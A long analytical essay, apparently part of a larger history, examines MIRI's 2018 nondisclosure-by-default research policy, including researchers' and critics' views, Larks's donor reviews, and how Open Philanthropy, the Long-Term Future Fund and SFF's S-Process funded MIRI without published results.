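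Soares also had some experience of sharing ideas too early. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood the purpose of the research. He blamed this partly on academic publishing in AI, which had no place for a paper reporting that its authors had been confused about something and were now slightly less confused. The papers he wrote for academic publication therefore explained the original confusion poorly, and he apologised for that.

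But the story of Faraday and Maxwell is an odd defence of secrecy, because Maxwell could find the equations only by reading what Faraday had written. Faraday did not do the simplifying himself, and if he had kept his notebooks private until he did, physicists might have waited much longer for the equations. Soares was probably right that most readers would get little out of MIRI's unfinished work, but the example suggests that one unusual reader can make up for all the others, and that such a reader does not need polished notes. Hobson's suggestion that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe fits the history better than MIRI's policy does.

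MIRI invited outsiders who cared about the same problems to get in touch, and perhaps to join. This might have brought in someone who could develop its ideas as Maxwell developed Faraday's, but MIRI would have had to recognise that person's ability, and the person would have had to take an interest in research they hadn't seen.

### Retreats without a comparison group

The most direct evidence for this argument came from MIRI's closed retreats and rooms, where researchers reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely. Soares said MIRI had observed this empirically, but he did not say how many people took part, how many noticed a difference, or what the ideas led to.

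People on a retreat are also away from their usual interruptions and spend a few days with colleagues on a problem they care about, which might loosen anyone's thinking whether or not the notes stay private. The participants presumably also knew what effect MIRI hoped for. A freer discussion may also produce more ideas without producing more good ones.

To isolate the effect of secrecy, MIRI could have run pairs of retreats of the same length in the same place, telling one group that its notes would go to other alignment researchers a month later and the other that nothing would leave the room. Judges who didn't know which group had written which notes would then have rated the ideas. With so few researchers, the results would have been noisy, but they would have provided some evidence. They would have provided little evidence about a policy meant to last for years, because the benefits of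 a week of privacy may not continue over a decade.

The historical examples are weak for a different reason, because writers remember the isolated thinkers who succeeded and rarely quote somebody who worked alone for three years and found nothing. Grothendieck's isolation also ended when he met the leading mathematicians of his time, who could tell whether his ideas were any good. Startup founders eventually have to leave stealth mode and sell something, and they find out fairly quickly if nobody wants it. MIRI was considering delays that might be very long, and it had no customers who could show it at the end that it was wrong.

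The researchers' reports deserve some weight, since only they can know that they have been holding back. The reports make it plausible that a private place to think is useful, but they give little idea of how long the privacy should last or whether the gain is larger than the loss of outside criticism. MIRI reported in December 2020 that the research had largely failed, but that doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows how the research would have gone in public. To his credit, Soares wrote that he was describing what he believed, and was not trying to give an argument that would persuade any rational person in his position.

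### A gamble worth taking

MIRI meant the policy to be less rigid than it sounds. If all the researchers on a project thought it should obviously be public, they were supposed to be able to release it without much bureaucracy. The policy was meant to relieve the pressure to decide too early, not to overrule researchers who had thought the matter through. But MIRI worried that people used to machine learning, where almost everyone publishes, would be too quick to call their own work obviously safe.

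*I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019) gives the view of someone doing the private research. Shlegeris, who split his time between technical work and recruitment, answered questions from the public that November, speaking for himself and not for MIRI. One reader asked whether the policy would hurt the research by cutting off outside criticism.

Shlegeris said he worried very little about losing criticism from people who wouldn't have engaged deeply with the work anyway. He did regret having less access to the ideas of the few who would, such as Paul Christiano, an adviser in the 2016 review who had made significant contributions to MIRI's research. Shlegeris also doubted that outside criticism helps much in a field so young. Physicists have had a long time to learn which kinds of argument go wrong, but alignment had no established community with that kind of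 judgment. He thought it plausible that people with different intuitions should therefore work separately for a while, in the hope that some of them would make progress that persuaded the others.

He acknowledged that MIRI, by engaging less with its critics, was "probably increasing the probability that we're barking completely up the wrong tree", but he thought the risk was worth taking.

Part of his reasoning was that MIRI's strategy hardly changed even when its staff talked to well-informed people who disagreed, such as Christiano. This is weaker support than it looks, because an organisation that rarely changes course after talking to its critics may have bad critics or be bad at listening. Shlegeris acknowledged that MIRI might be too confused about the questions for such talks to help. He also said that individual researchers, himself included, often changed their minds after these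 conversations, and that he sometimes changed his after talking to people who weren't deeply engaged.

The isolation was partial. Another participant in the discussion estimated that MIRI's leaders and Christiano had spent more than 25 hours, and perhaps more than 100, arguing about the merits of their research agendas. He thought each side could state the other's position on a fair number of points well enough to pass for a supporter. But Shlegeris described a recent conversation with an alignment researcher from another organisation in which each knew things from work that they couldn't tell the other. One of them compared their situation to that of two people sliding on ice who have pushed off from each other and can no longer touch to correct their course.

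Before he joined MIRI, Shlegeris tried to work out from its public writing whether its research directions were good, and he thought he had done a pretty bad job of it. He joined because Soares had impressed him on computer science and physics, Yudkowsky seemed very smart, and MIRI needed his programming skills. He had no strong view of his own about why the work made sense. In 2019 he still sometimes wondered whether he should spend more time evaluating the research and less time doing it. An outsider who trusted MIRI because people like Shlegeris worked there would have been relying partly on his trust in Soares and Yudkowsky.

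### Secrets between colleagues

Privacy at MIRI limited what researchers could discuss with one another, though it is supposed to let them talk freely, according to Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017 and contributed to logical induction. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that MIRI became very secretive about research in her last year there, and that many of her colleagues had secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were to talk instead to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

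Taylor left MIRI before Soares publicly explained the policy in November 2018. But Bensinger, whom Shlegeris quoted, said that MIRI had announced its nondisclosure-by-default policy in April 2017, so her time there probably overlapped with the policy's first months.

She also disagreed with MIRI's leaders about security and about how soon human-level AI would arrive. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating the date, people discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about it would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous the forecasts were. She found it hard to object to the secrecy because objecting would have meant discussing what she was supposed to keep secret. Much of her post concerns her own and other people's mental health troubles. Commenters disputed the causes at length, but that dispute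 has little bearing on how to judge MIRI's research.

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that she had misunderstood him in several of the conversations she described. For example, he said she had presented one concrete plan for surviving advanced AI as something MIRI had to do, when he had offered it as his best current idea, without much confidence in it. He recalled regular miscommunication of this kind before she left. He didn't mention the rule about not asking colleagues.

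Other commenters thought the rule sounded normal. People who do classified work for a government often can't discuss a project with their own team, and sometimes can't admit that it exists. Taylor answered that MIRI's rule protected hardly anything, because it concealed who had recently started on a secret project, and nobody could reconstruct an AI technique from that. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying which one. She suspected that the rule's real effect, and perhaps its purpose, was to isolate people from one another.

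Her practical point seems right to me, but the guess about motives doesn't follow from it, because organisations often adopt clumsy security rules. The comparison with classified work is also less reassuring than it sounds, because governments normally clear some officials outside a secret project to inspect it, and MIRI had not said that anyone outside had such a role.

Another reply suggested that many researchers had preferred to say little because it was simpler. They might suspect that they could say more without breaking a rule, but find it tiring to keep track of what was allowed. Taylor responded that the rule she described was mandatory. Both may be true, since people can follow a mandatory rule and also, to be safe, keep quiet about things it doesn't cover. In that case outsiders would also miss out on work that everyone at MIRI considered harmless. Releasing such work takes little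 bureaucracy, but someone still has to ask whether it can be released.

MIRI may have relaxed the internal secrecy later. In November 2018, Shlegeris predicted that it would hire about ten engineers over the following year, but it hired about five. He explained that he had become pickier, partly because MIRI had little management and its engineers had to choose their own work. They therefore needed a good understanding of everything the group was doing. A team like that would be hard to run if nobody could ask colleagues about their work.

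If the rule lasted, it would have weakened criticism from colleagues, the main substitute for outside criticism. Researchers can't point out mistakes in a project they can't ask about, and the executive in the middle has to notice every useful connection alone. The rule would also have reduced the value of an insider's opinion of MIRI's research as a whole, because most insiders would have known only part of it.

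### What philosophers noticed

MIRI published its work on decision theory, so that work offers a partial test of what MIRI lost by keeping to itself. Suppose you and an exact copy of yourself must each choose, separately, whether to cooperate or to betray the other. You both do better if you both cooperate than if you both betray, but each gains a little by betraying, whatever the other does. Causal decision theory, a leading theory among philosophers, recommends betrayal, because your choice can't cause your copy's choice. MIRI's functional decision theory recommends cooperation, because you and your copy reason the same way and will reach the same answer.

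By 2019 the philosophers Will MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz had both criticised the theory. MacAskill argued that MIRI was usually asking which procedure for making decisions works best, whereas causal decision theory is an account of what makes a particular act rational. A supporter of causal decision theory can agree that we should build machines that cooperate with their copies, if those machines get better results. He therefore found it odd that MIRI's paper treated the theories as rivals. Schwarz complained that the paper didn't engage properly with earlier philosophical work, including papers by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier.

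Shlegeris found the arguments against the theory itself unpersuasive but guessed that the complaints about neglected literature were "completely legitimate". A defender of the theory in the same discussion rejected MacAskill's distinction but conceded that the paper was poorly situated in the philosophical literature, because the AI researchers who wrote it didn't know that literature well. He thought MIRI wasn't very good at talking to philosophers and had too many other priorities to put in the effort.

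A review of AI safety research written for donors at the end of 2019 came to a similar view. The reviewer thought that the philosophers' objections to the theory mostly failed, but that the philosophers had convincingly shown that MIRI's researchers hadn't properly understood the academic work they were criticising. The reviewer also thought that MIRI's secrecy had probably made its isolation from academia worse. MIRI asked the reviewer to add that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field, had recently accepted another of its papers on decision theory, "Cheating Death in Damascus".

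Philosophers found the misreadings in the first paper because MIRI had published it. If MIRI's private research contained similar misreadings, only its staff could have noticed them.

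## 2018 and 2019: small donors are asked to give without results to read

MIRI opened its annual fundraiser four days after it announced the nondisclosure policy. A large funder like Open Philanthropy could ask MIRI for a private briefing, but someone with a few thousand dollars to give mostly had to rely on public information, and MIRI had just said it would release much less.

The most thorough guide for small donors was an annual review of AI safety research by Larks, a pseudonymous analyst with a background in institutional investment. Larks had given to MIRI for many years but stopped a year after the 2017 review. That review had ended by calling MIRI's work a long-shot bet on one view of the future, but "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right.

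### Judging research like an investment

Each winter Larks read many of the year's papers and compared each organisation's output with its budget, to get a rough idea of what donations had funded. Larks also divided each organisation's reserves by its planned spending for the following year, to see how urgently it needed more money. At the end of 2019, for example, MIRI had about $9.35 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020, so its reserves would last about 1.4 years.

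Larks counted papers and largely ignored workshops and outreach. Papers were easier to measure, and Larks thought progress would come from persuading AI researchers with good technical work. The reviews relied mainly on public information, which readers could check. Larks thought many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area instead looked for somebody very clever who "gets it" and backed that person. This approach had some merit, but Larks worried it sent too much money to people who talked well or knew the funder socially.

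Larks also had a theory that a new group, which has no record, should get its money from people who know it closely. As the group matures and its results become easier to verify, it can turn to a larger pool of less expert funders, as a startup does when it sells shares to the public. MIRI was eighteen years old and, by Larks's account, the largest group working purely on existential risk from AI, but it had just become harder for strangers to assess. On Larks's theory, it should have gone back to relying on people who knew it closely.

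MIRI's research was already hard for outsiders to judge before the nondisclosure policy. When Larks asked MIRI for its top achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to posts on its research forum. Larks found them interesting but treated them as work in progress, and put off judging them until MIRI turned them into papers. Judged by published papers, 2017 looked like a poor year after the success of logical induction, but a reader who gave the posts full credit might have thought that MIRI was speeding up. Larks warned that MIRI could end up producing a lot of valuable work that outsiders found harder and harder to read.

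This way of counting also affects Larks's statement that MIRI published "essentially nothing" in 2018, with a few exceptions. Larks wanted finished papers, and MIRI had gone quiet by that standard. But MIRI listed more than twenty research posts from that year, along with a paper on the ways a measure goes wrong once people rely on it, so specialists still had plenty to read. Larks praised *Embedded Agency* as an intuitive explanation of MIRI's problems, but thought that people who had worked through the older material would find little new in it.

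### Paying for secrets

Larks found the new policy "very awkward to deal with". If donors give money to anybody who says their work is important and has to be secret, charlatans will take advantage of them. But if they refuse to fund secret work, they encourage researchers to reveal dangerous ideas to get funding. Larks even wondered whether it was wise to tell the public that somebody else was doing secret research.

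The second half of this dilemma depends on what donors do as a group. MIRI was very unlikely to publish a dangerous theorem to win back one person's $5,000, but it might have felt some pressure if most donors had followed the same rule. A widely read reviewer can help make a rule common. The first half applies even to a single donor, who can waste the whole $5,000.

Larks took MIRI's reasons for secrecy seriously. If somebody had to do secret research to save the world, Larks thought, it wasn't clear that anyone was much better placed than MIRI. MIRI had already decided in 2010, for similar reasons, not to publish at least one idea that Larks knew of. As far as Larks knew, MIRI had never released it, and perhaps everybody had forgotten about it.

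But Larks listed some other, simple reasons why a group might publish nothing. The researchers might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, or they might enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they had exciting secrets. They might also be doing something bad and want to hide it.

Self-deception is the hardest of these for a donor to detect. Someone who meets the staff may notice that they are evasive or can't answer basic questions. But researchers who have fooled themselves will be just as sincere and enthusiastic as researchers who have made a real discovery. In 2019 Larks added that the apparent intelligence of MIRI's staff suggested they at least believed in their work. Larks found limited comfort in this, because history has many examples of talented, reclusive teams that spent years on pointless work.

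Larks also thought that secrecy could harm the field even if the research was excellent. In Larks's simple model of how AI safety succeeds, researchers find interesting problems and solve them, and both the problems and the solutions attract new people who do the same. If the best work stays hidden, the field looks unproductive to the people it needs to attract.

One commenter on the 2019 review was amused that Larks worried in one paragraph that MIRI had no good research, and in the next that it was hiding the field's best research. The two worries are compatible, because Larks didn't know whether the research was good. With the research kept secret, donors might be paying for nothing, or the field might be losing something valuable.

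### Ways of trusting a secret project

In 2018 Larks considered several ways in which a donor might safely fund work that nobody outside could read.

A donor could rely on researchers of exceptional integrity, whose moral code the donor understood and trusted. Larks wanted people who were "impeccably deontologically moral", meaning that they would keep to moral rules even when breaking one seemed likely to do more good. This matters for MIRI because people who believe that humanity's survival depends on their project have a strong motive to mislead its donors. Larks didn't think that MIRI's staff met this standard, and said the same of many other organisations. Even if they had met it, donors would have been protected only against dishonesty, since an honest researcher can still be wrong about how good the work is.

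Major donors could instead become insiders, read the secret work and confirm that it deserved support. Larks pointed out that with enough large donors, MIRI could decide it didn't need small ones. If it still wanted them, the large donors could publicly endorse its work. Larks didn't know of MIRI doing this, and joked that if it was, its success in hiding it was perhaps reassuring. The idea was practical, since Christiano and Dewey had done something like it for logical induction in 2016. But an endorsement is informative only if the insider would withhold it from bad work, and if small donors can find out how much the insider has read.

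Larks's last suggestion was more of a hope that MIRI's employees would leak any wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. Such leaks might expose fraud or mistreatment of staff, but they would do much less to expose mediocre research, because an employee who thinks a project is going slowly has no wrongdoing to report. If the secrecy between colleagues that Taylor described had lasted, few employees would also have known enough to judge the whole programme.

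### The verdict in code

Larks wrote the final decisions in rot13, a simple code that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. Anyone who wants to read the decisions can decode them.

Larks wrote in the encoded 2018 verdict that MIRI's lack of disclosure ruled out donating to it "in good faith" that year, despite Larks's many years of giving and high opinion of its earlier work. Larks also noted that MIRI had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation in the review, except perhaps Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Larks instead gave some money to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and some to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a much smaller organisation.

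Larks is unlikely to have reached this verdict out of ignorance of MIRI or hostility to it. Larks had been a summer fellow there when it had its old name, had friends on the staff, and thanked MIRI for being very generous with its time. MIRI had also seen a draft of the section about it.

Larks repeated the verdict almost word for word in 2019 but dropped the remark about reserves. Readers had persuaded Larks that about eighteen months of reserves was more reasonable than a year, and MIRI had slightly less than that by the end of 2019, which is consistent with the omission. CHAI had enough for about 2.2 years, and Larks planned to give to it anyway. So MIRI's reserves can't have been decisive by then, although its large budget still counted against it.

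GCRI is an even better comparison. It had meant to expand in 2019, but its output fell. Larks still planned to donate, in case this was only unlucky timing, and wanted to see more the following year. A group that published openly could therefore have one year of low output without losing Larks's support. MIRI couldn't expect the same patience, because Larks might wait another year and still learn nothing about whether its research was going well.

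Larks also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done, without making them apply. A donor who pays afterwards doesn't have to guess whether the work will succeed. Donors could in theory do the same for secret research by promising to reward MIRI for whatever it eventually released, but MIRI would then earn more by releasing more, and the donors would again be paying researchers to reveal hazards.

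Donors could still check how MIRI spent its money, though not what its staff had discovered. A reader of the 2019 review thought that $6 million was a lot for a staff of eighteen, or about $333,000 each. MIRI's chief operating officer answered that it had thirty staff, and that spending had risen mainly because MIRI had doubled in size since 2017. After a few more messages, the two agreed that pay and related costs would come to roughly $142,000 per employee in 2020, which cleared up the reader's reasonable suspicion.

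### What silence tells a donor

A research group's silence is normally a bad sign, but it is weaker evidence when the group has promised to stay silent whatever happens. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much weaker.

Suppose 30 of 100 research groups are productive. In a given year, 80% of the productive groups publish something good, and so do 20% of the others, through luck or by making weak work look strong. The groups with a good publication then include 24 productive ones and 14 unproductive ones, so a donor who sees a good publication should put the chance that the group is productive at 24 in 38, or about 63%. Only 6 of the 62 groups that stay silent are productive, so silence lowers the estimate from 30% to about 10%.

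Now suppose that every group has a policy of publishing nothing. All 100 are silent and 30 are still productive, so the donor's estimate that any one group is productive stays at 30%. This estimate is fairer to a good group than treating its silence as failure, but it gives the donor no way to tell the groups apart. A donor who only supports groups that are more likely than not to be productive would have funded 24 of the 30 good groups when all were free to publish, and now funds none of them.

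Adopting a nondisclosure policy may itself be evidence that a group is unproductive. Suppose that 10% of 30 productive groups adopt one, compared with 20% of 70 unproductive groups, which have more to gain from hiding their results. Then 3 productive groups and 14 unproductive ones have the policy. The chance that a group with the policy is productive is 3 out of 17, or about 18%, before the donor has waited to see what it produces.

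MIRI's supporters could reverse the assumption and argue that groups that make real discoveries have more to fear from publishing, so perhaps 20% of productive groups adopt the policy and only 10% of the others. The policy then raises the estimate to 6 out of 13, or about 46%. Larks's list of bad reasons for silence supports the original assumption, and MIRI's argument about information hazards supports the reversed one. Nobody had a sample of secretive research groups to estimate the real rates from.

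One commenter on the 2019 review pointed out that MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, which was a real result. This is decent evidence that MIRI did not invent its caution to cover up a failure. But it doesn't show how many results of that quality MIRI had in 2018, because a habitually secretive group will be secretive in bad years too.

### Two replies to Larks

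Two commenters on the 2019 review answered Larks at some length. One, a researcher who published the vast majority of their MIRI-funded work, thought it fair to judge a group only by its public output but argued that a nondisclosure policy shouldn't disqualify it. Donors know that part of every gift pays for managers and office rent, which don't directly produce anything, and sensible donors look at what the charity achieves overall. A donor could likewise treat MIRI's private research as a cost and ask whether the public research was worth the whole price.

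This is a good answer to anyone who rejects secretive groups on principle. It sets a minimum value for MIRI's work, since any value in the private research would be additional. But MIRI didn't obviously pass the test. In 2019 it spent about $6 million, and Larks summarised two papers led by people at MIRI or associated with it, and thought one of them excellent. CHAI spent $2 million, and Larks summarised five of its papers and a book. Counting papers is a crude way to compare research, but to choose MIRI over CHAI, a donor who valued MIRI's private work at nothing would have needed to think its public papers were several times better than CHAI's.

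Silence also becomes informative again when a group publishes some of its results, though less so than when it publishes everything. If all 100 groups kept most results private, but 30% of the productive ones and 10% of the others released a good result in a given year, a release would raise the donor's estimate that a group is productive from 30% to 56%, and a year without one would lower it to 25%. The first reply is therefore right that donors could still learn something from MIRI's public work, though they learned less than they would have from a group that published whatever it finished.

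The other commenter had supported giving to MIRI for several years and still did. They had found most of its technical research confusing and had never relied on other experts to check it. They trusted MIRI because they understood how its leaders reasoned, and because that reasoning had led MIRI to recognise the danger from AI when universities had not. When *Embedded Agency* appeared, they felt for the first time that they understood what guided the technical work, and they found it sensible. Secrecy withheld little that a donor like this relied on, since the papers hadn't been their reason for giving.

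The commenter also doubted that anyone had checked MIRI's work much more closely when it was public. Most academics had shown no interest. A few independent thinkers, including Christiano, had engaged with it, but he had already said he didn't see why the approach would succeed, so MIRI could hardly have received much more negative feedback from him. Another reader objected that Open Philanthropy had commissioned reviews and later made a large grant because of logical induction. The commenter agreed, but said that Open Philanthropy's support had not been a major factor for them.

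The objection was stronger than this exchange suggests. Public scrutiny of MIRI had been thin, but it had found gaps in a proof and neglected literature in its decision theory, and it had won over the expert behind the $3.75 million grant. When scrutiny is this rare, even a small amount can matter a great deal. The commenter had also changed their mind because of something MIRI had published.

It is also risky to infer the quality of MIRI's research from its early warnings about AI, because somebody can be among the first to see a problem and still be no good at solving it. Open Philanthropy had judged the two separately in 2016.

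The commenter also thought the secrecy was bad for public discussion and not very helpful for recruitment, and hoped MIRI would write up at least a few clear results over the next few years. One candidate was Soares's solution to an early version of the "tiling agents" problem, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor it builds. Soares hadn't yet published the solution, but the commenter believed his claim to have found it. The commenter also relied on MIRI's yearly statements about its progress, to which Larks gave little weight. Without them, the commenter feared, supporters might wait five years and then learn that MIRI had long suspected its research was doomed.

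Some donors relied more on other people's judgment. In an undated comment, JoshuaFox, a regular donor, wrote that MIRI's approach to openness made him wonder whether it was effective. He kept giving because of its regular updates, the research it still published and the support it had from people "in the know". Many donors have to decide this way, and how well it works depends on whether the people in the know have read the private research or are also trusting somebody else. A small donor couldn't easily tell which, since even Shlegeris had joined MIRI largely on trust.

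### What happened to donations

Soares had predicted that the policy would make fundraising harder. Donations fell in both years, but the figures don't show how much of the decline the policy caused.

In 2018, MIRI received gifts from 637 contributors, 16% fewer than in 2017. The number of new donors fell by 27%, while the number of returning donors kept growing. The drop in new donors is weak evidence that secrecy put off people who had no reason yet to trust MIRI, because MIRI announced the policy only in late November, and few potential donors could have been reacting to it before then.

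The price of cryptocurrency better explains much of the change. Bitcoin and similar currencies were very valuable in December 2017, and people who had made large profits on them gave some away. Cryptocurrency made up 42% of MIRI's donations in 2017 but only 23% in 2018, a fall of $1.2 million. MIRI's total fell by 12% to just over $5.1 million, which implies a drop of only about $0.7 million. Income from all other sources, including institutional grants, must therefore have risen by about $0.5 million.

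A single supporter could also change the total more than hundreds of ordinary donors could. An anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave $1.02 million in 2018, about a fifth of MIRI's income for the year and the largest gift it had ever received from an individual. If that person had waited until January, MIRI's 2018 income would have been much lower, for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

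MIRI's 2018 winter appeal began four days after MIRI announced the nondisclosure policy. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI, 2018), passing its first target of $500,000 but falling short of its second, $1.2 million. A year later, MIRI set a goal of $1 million and reported receiving $601,120, including matching money, from more than 250 donors. The amount had fallen by more than a third and the number of donors by roughly a quarter.

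The second appeal is the better test, because donors had by then seen a full year of nondisclosure. The amount of extra money a gift could attract had also changed. In a matching scheme, a sponsor promises to add money to what other people give. This increases the total directly, and it also encourages people to give more, or to give during the appeal rather than at another time. MIRI attributed much of its success in 2018 to several such schemes, including one for gifts in Ethereum, one run by professional poker players and one on Facebook.

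MIRI's *January 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reports that about 240 donors had given more than $526,000 before matching. Of that, $67,484 arrived in the first twenty seconds of Giving Tuesday, an annual day for charitable donations, presumably because donors wanted to claim Facebook's matching money before it ran out. The final total was about $75,000 higher, so matching can have directly added at most that much in 2019. Without the same figure for 2018, it is impossible to tell how much donors' own giving fell between the two appeals.

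Donors also had other reasons to give elsewhere. MIRI had grown quickly and had large institutional funders, so someone who approved of the secrecy could still conclude that a smaller group needed the money more. Larks gave both reasons but put the lack of disclosure first, and is the clearest documented case of a donor MIRI lost because of the policy. JoshuaFox responded in the opposite way. To find out which response was more common, MIRI could have asked the people who gave in 2018 but not in 2019 why they had stopped. Judging by its donor counts, there were at least several dozen of them, few enough to survey with a short questionnaire.

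## 2019 to 2021: how large funders decided without published results

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, gave it more money each year after the nondisclosure policy began, going from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.3 million in 2019 and $4.38 million in 2020. A funder that large could have asked to see the private research, just as two of Open Philanthropy's people had seen logical induction in 2016. Neither Open Philanthropy nor any other large funder mentioned doing so when explaining its grants.

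### Open Philanthropy's committee

In early 2019 Open Philanthropy changed how it set the size of its grants to MIRI and several other large grantees in effective altruism. It formed a small committee of staff and outside advisers who knew the organisations, instead of asking one programme officer for a recommendation. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, which doesn't name the members, the committee read materials that the organisations submitted and met to discuss them. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the organisations and could save some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the members' allocations.

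Open Philanthropy averaged the members' votes, instead of looking for a majority or a consensus, to leave room for individual judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five members would give MIRI nothing, $1 million, $1 million, $2 million and $6 million. The average is $2 million, twice what it would be if the most enthusiastic member had voted for $1 million. Giving one person that much influence makes sense if they understand the research better than the others do, and less sense if they merely like the staff. An outsider who sees only the final figure can't tell which was true, or whether any member was unusually enthusiastic.

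Open Philanthropy admitted that it wasn't providing "the level of accountability, oversight and vetting that we ideally would like to". It found it hard to understand each grantee as well as its share of the grantee's funding warranted, and hoped that involving more people would help. It also warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations.

MIRI (2019) announced the first grant set by the committee, $2,112,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy raised the total to $2,652,500 that November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains the grant in only a few sentences. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its past write-ups, and the committee's votes had determined the amount. Committee members reviewed this text but did not write it.

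A year later Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7,703,750, again over two years, and explained the decision in almost the same words. MIRI (2020) described the grant as its largest to date. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it would cover roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021.

Open Philanthropy's published case for a $7.7 million grant relied on its past write-ups from 2016 and 2017. Its experts had been unimpressed in 2016, and one anonymous researcher had admired logical induction in 2017, but MIRI had finished that work before it began the 2017 research directions. The case therefore contained no evidence about the research MIRI was most excited about at the time.

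Open Philanthropy could have defended funding MIRI without published results. It had claimed only that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, not that it was probably good, and a long shot can still be worth funding after several years without results. But a funder who reasons this way needs some idea of what would make it stop. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had set itself a rough deadline for seeing a stronger case for MIRI, and the review of logical induction provided that case. Open Philanthropy published neither a newer case nor a new deadline with its 2019 and 2020 grants.

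### The Long-Term Future Fund

A small donor who found MIRI too hard to judge could leave the decision to the Long-Term Future Fund, one of several funds whose managers choose where donations go. The fund gave MIRI about $529,000 in 2018, nearly all of it before the nondisclosure announcement.

Nick Beckstead, then the sole manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, awarded MIRI $488,994 in August. He explained in EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) that he had set that round's grants roughly in proportion to each organisation's staff numbers, with some extra for MIRI because donors had shown more interest in this fund than in a sister fund he also managed. He suggested that the organisations use the money to save their employees' time, for instance by paying for better electronics or childcare. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinions of the organisations. Beckstead had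 been the lead investigator for Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI, so his August grant gave donors no new assessment of the research.

A new team of five managers made the other grant, for $40,000, a week after MIRI announced its policy. Zhu, Toner and colleagues (2018) said in *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* that they had kept the application process very short to finish before the main donation season. The money was for the new research directions, which the managers considered "one promising approach" to alignment. The only evidence they cited in EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) was MIRI's own fundraising post, which described how it had used extra money that year.

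Oliver Habryka, one of the five, gave fuller reasons for a $50,000 grant in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). Logical induction had surprised him, and he took it as some evidence that MIRI's methods could make progress at all, which he had doubted, but he was unsure how fast MIRI was progressing. He thought highly of the staff, who included early employees of several good startups and Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. He considered MIRI's operations team the most competent he had dealt with at any organisation. He also noted that many people he trusted supported MIRI, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

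Habryka's most unusual argument was about integrity. MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when it brought them neither money nor status, and he took this as a strong sign that they would make good decisions even against their own incentives. He expected that if MIRI did something odd that he couldn't understand, it would often still be right. This is a reason to trust MIRI about something like nondisclosure, though he didn't mention the policy. But people can also work for years without reward on a wrong idea.

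Habryka kept the grant small because MIRI's finances were solid. He said he would think very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars a year to give away, and that he was confused about how much good more money would do at MIRI.

When the fund gave MIRI another $100,000 in April 2020, Helen Toner wrote in EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020) that MIRI was hard to evaluate, partly because much of its research was private. She still thought there was enough evidence of good work, and cited the team's track record, some recent hires and a decision theory paper that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted.

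In the same report, her colleague Matt Wage recommended $68,200 for Rethink Priorities, a research group that often published its results, partly because its public work would make it "pretty clear whether they're doing good research". The group and its supporters would learn faster which research was useful and whether to stop funding it. MIRI's supporters couldn't expect to learn this nearly as quickly.

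### How the S-Process turns opinions into money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed its own money and that of other donors, mainly Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. It used a procedure called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". For the round in late 2020, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) describes roughly these steps:

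1. Organisations apply, and six people called recommenders assess them.
2. For each applicant, every recommender enters a curve in a spreadsheet. The curve gives the value of one more dollar at each level of funding, and normally falls as the organisation gets more money.
3. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
4. Each funder enters similar curves for the recommenders, which express how much the funder values deferring to each of them.
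5. The spreadsheet simulates what would happen if the funders delegated different sums to different recommenders.
6. The funders look at the results, make final adjustments and decide what to give.

A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows how one recommender can produce a large grant. Ann thinks the first dollar to MIRI is worth 10 points, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $400,000. She thinks the first dollar to another group is worth 5 points, falling steadily to zero at $200,000. A funder lets her direct $300,000. She gives MIRI the first $200,000, after which the next dollar to either group is worth 5 points. Both values fall at the same rate from there, so she splits the remaining $100,000 evenly, and MIRI ends up with $250,000. Ben has his own $300,000 to direct and thinks MIRI is worthless. He gives it nothing, but his low score doesn't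 reduce the amount Ann gave.

The fund said it had designed the process to favour grants that at least one recommender was excited about, so the results did not represent the group's average opinion. Ben could veto the group's official endorsement of MIRI, but a funder could still make the grant.

This design suits unusual research, which a committee might reject because most members don't understand it. It also gives a weak research group several chances to win over a recommender. If each of six recommenders independently has a 15% chance of being wrongly excited about the group, the chance that at least one is excited is 1 − 0.85<sup>6</sup>, or about 62%. Discussion can correct some of these mistakes, because a sceptical recommender can point to a flaw in a published paper, but no recommender could do this with research that only MIRI's staff had read.

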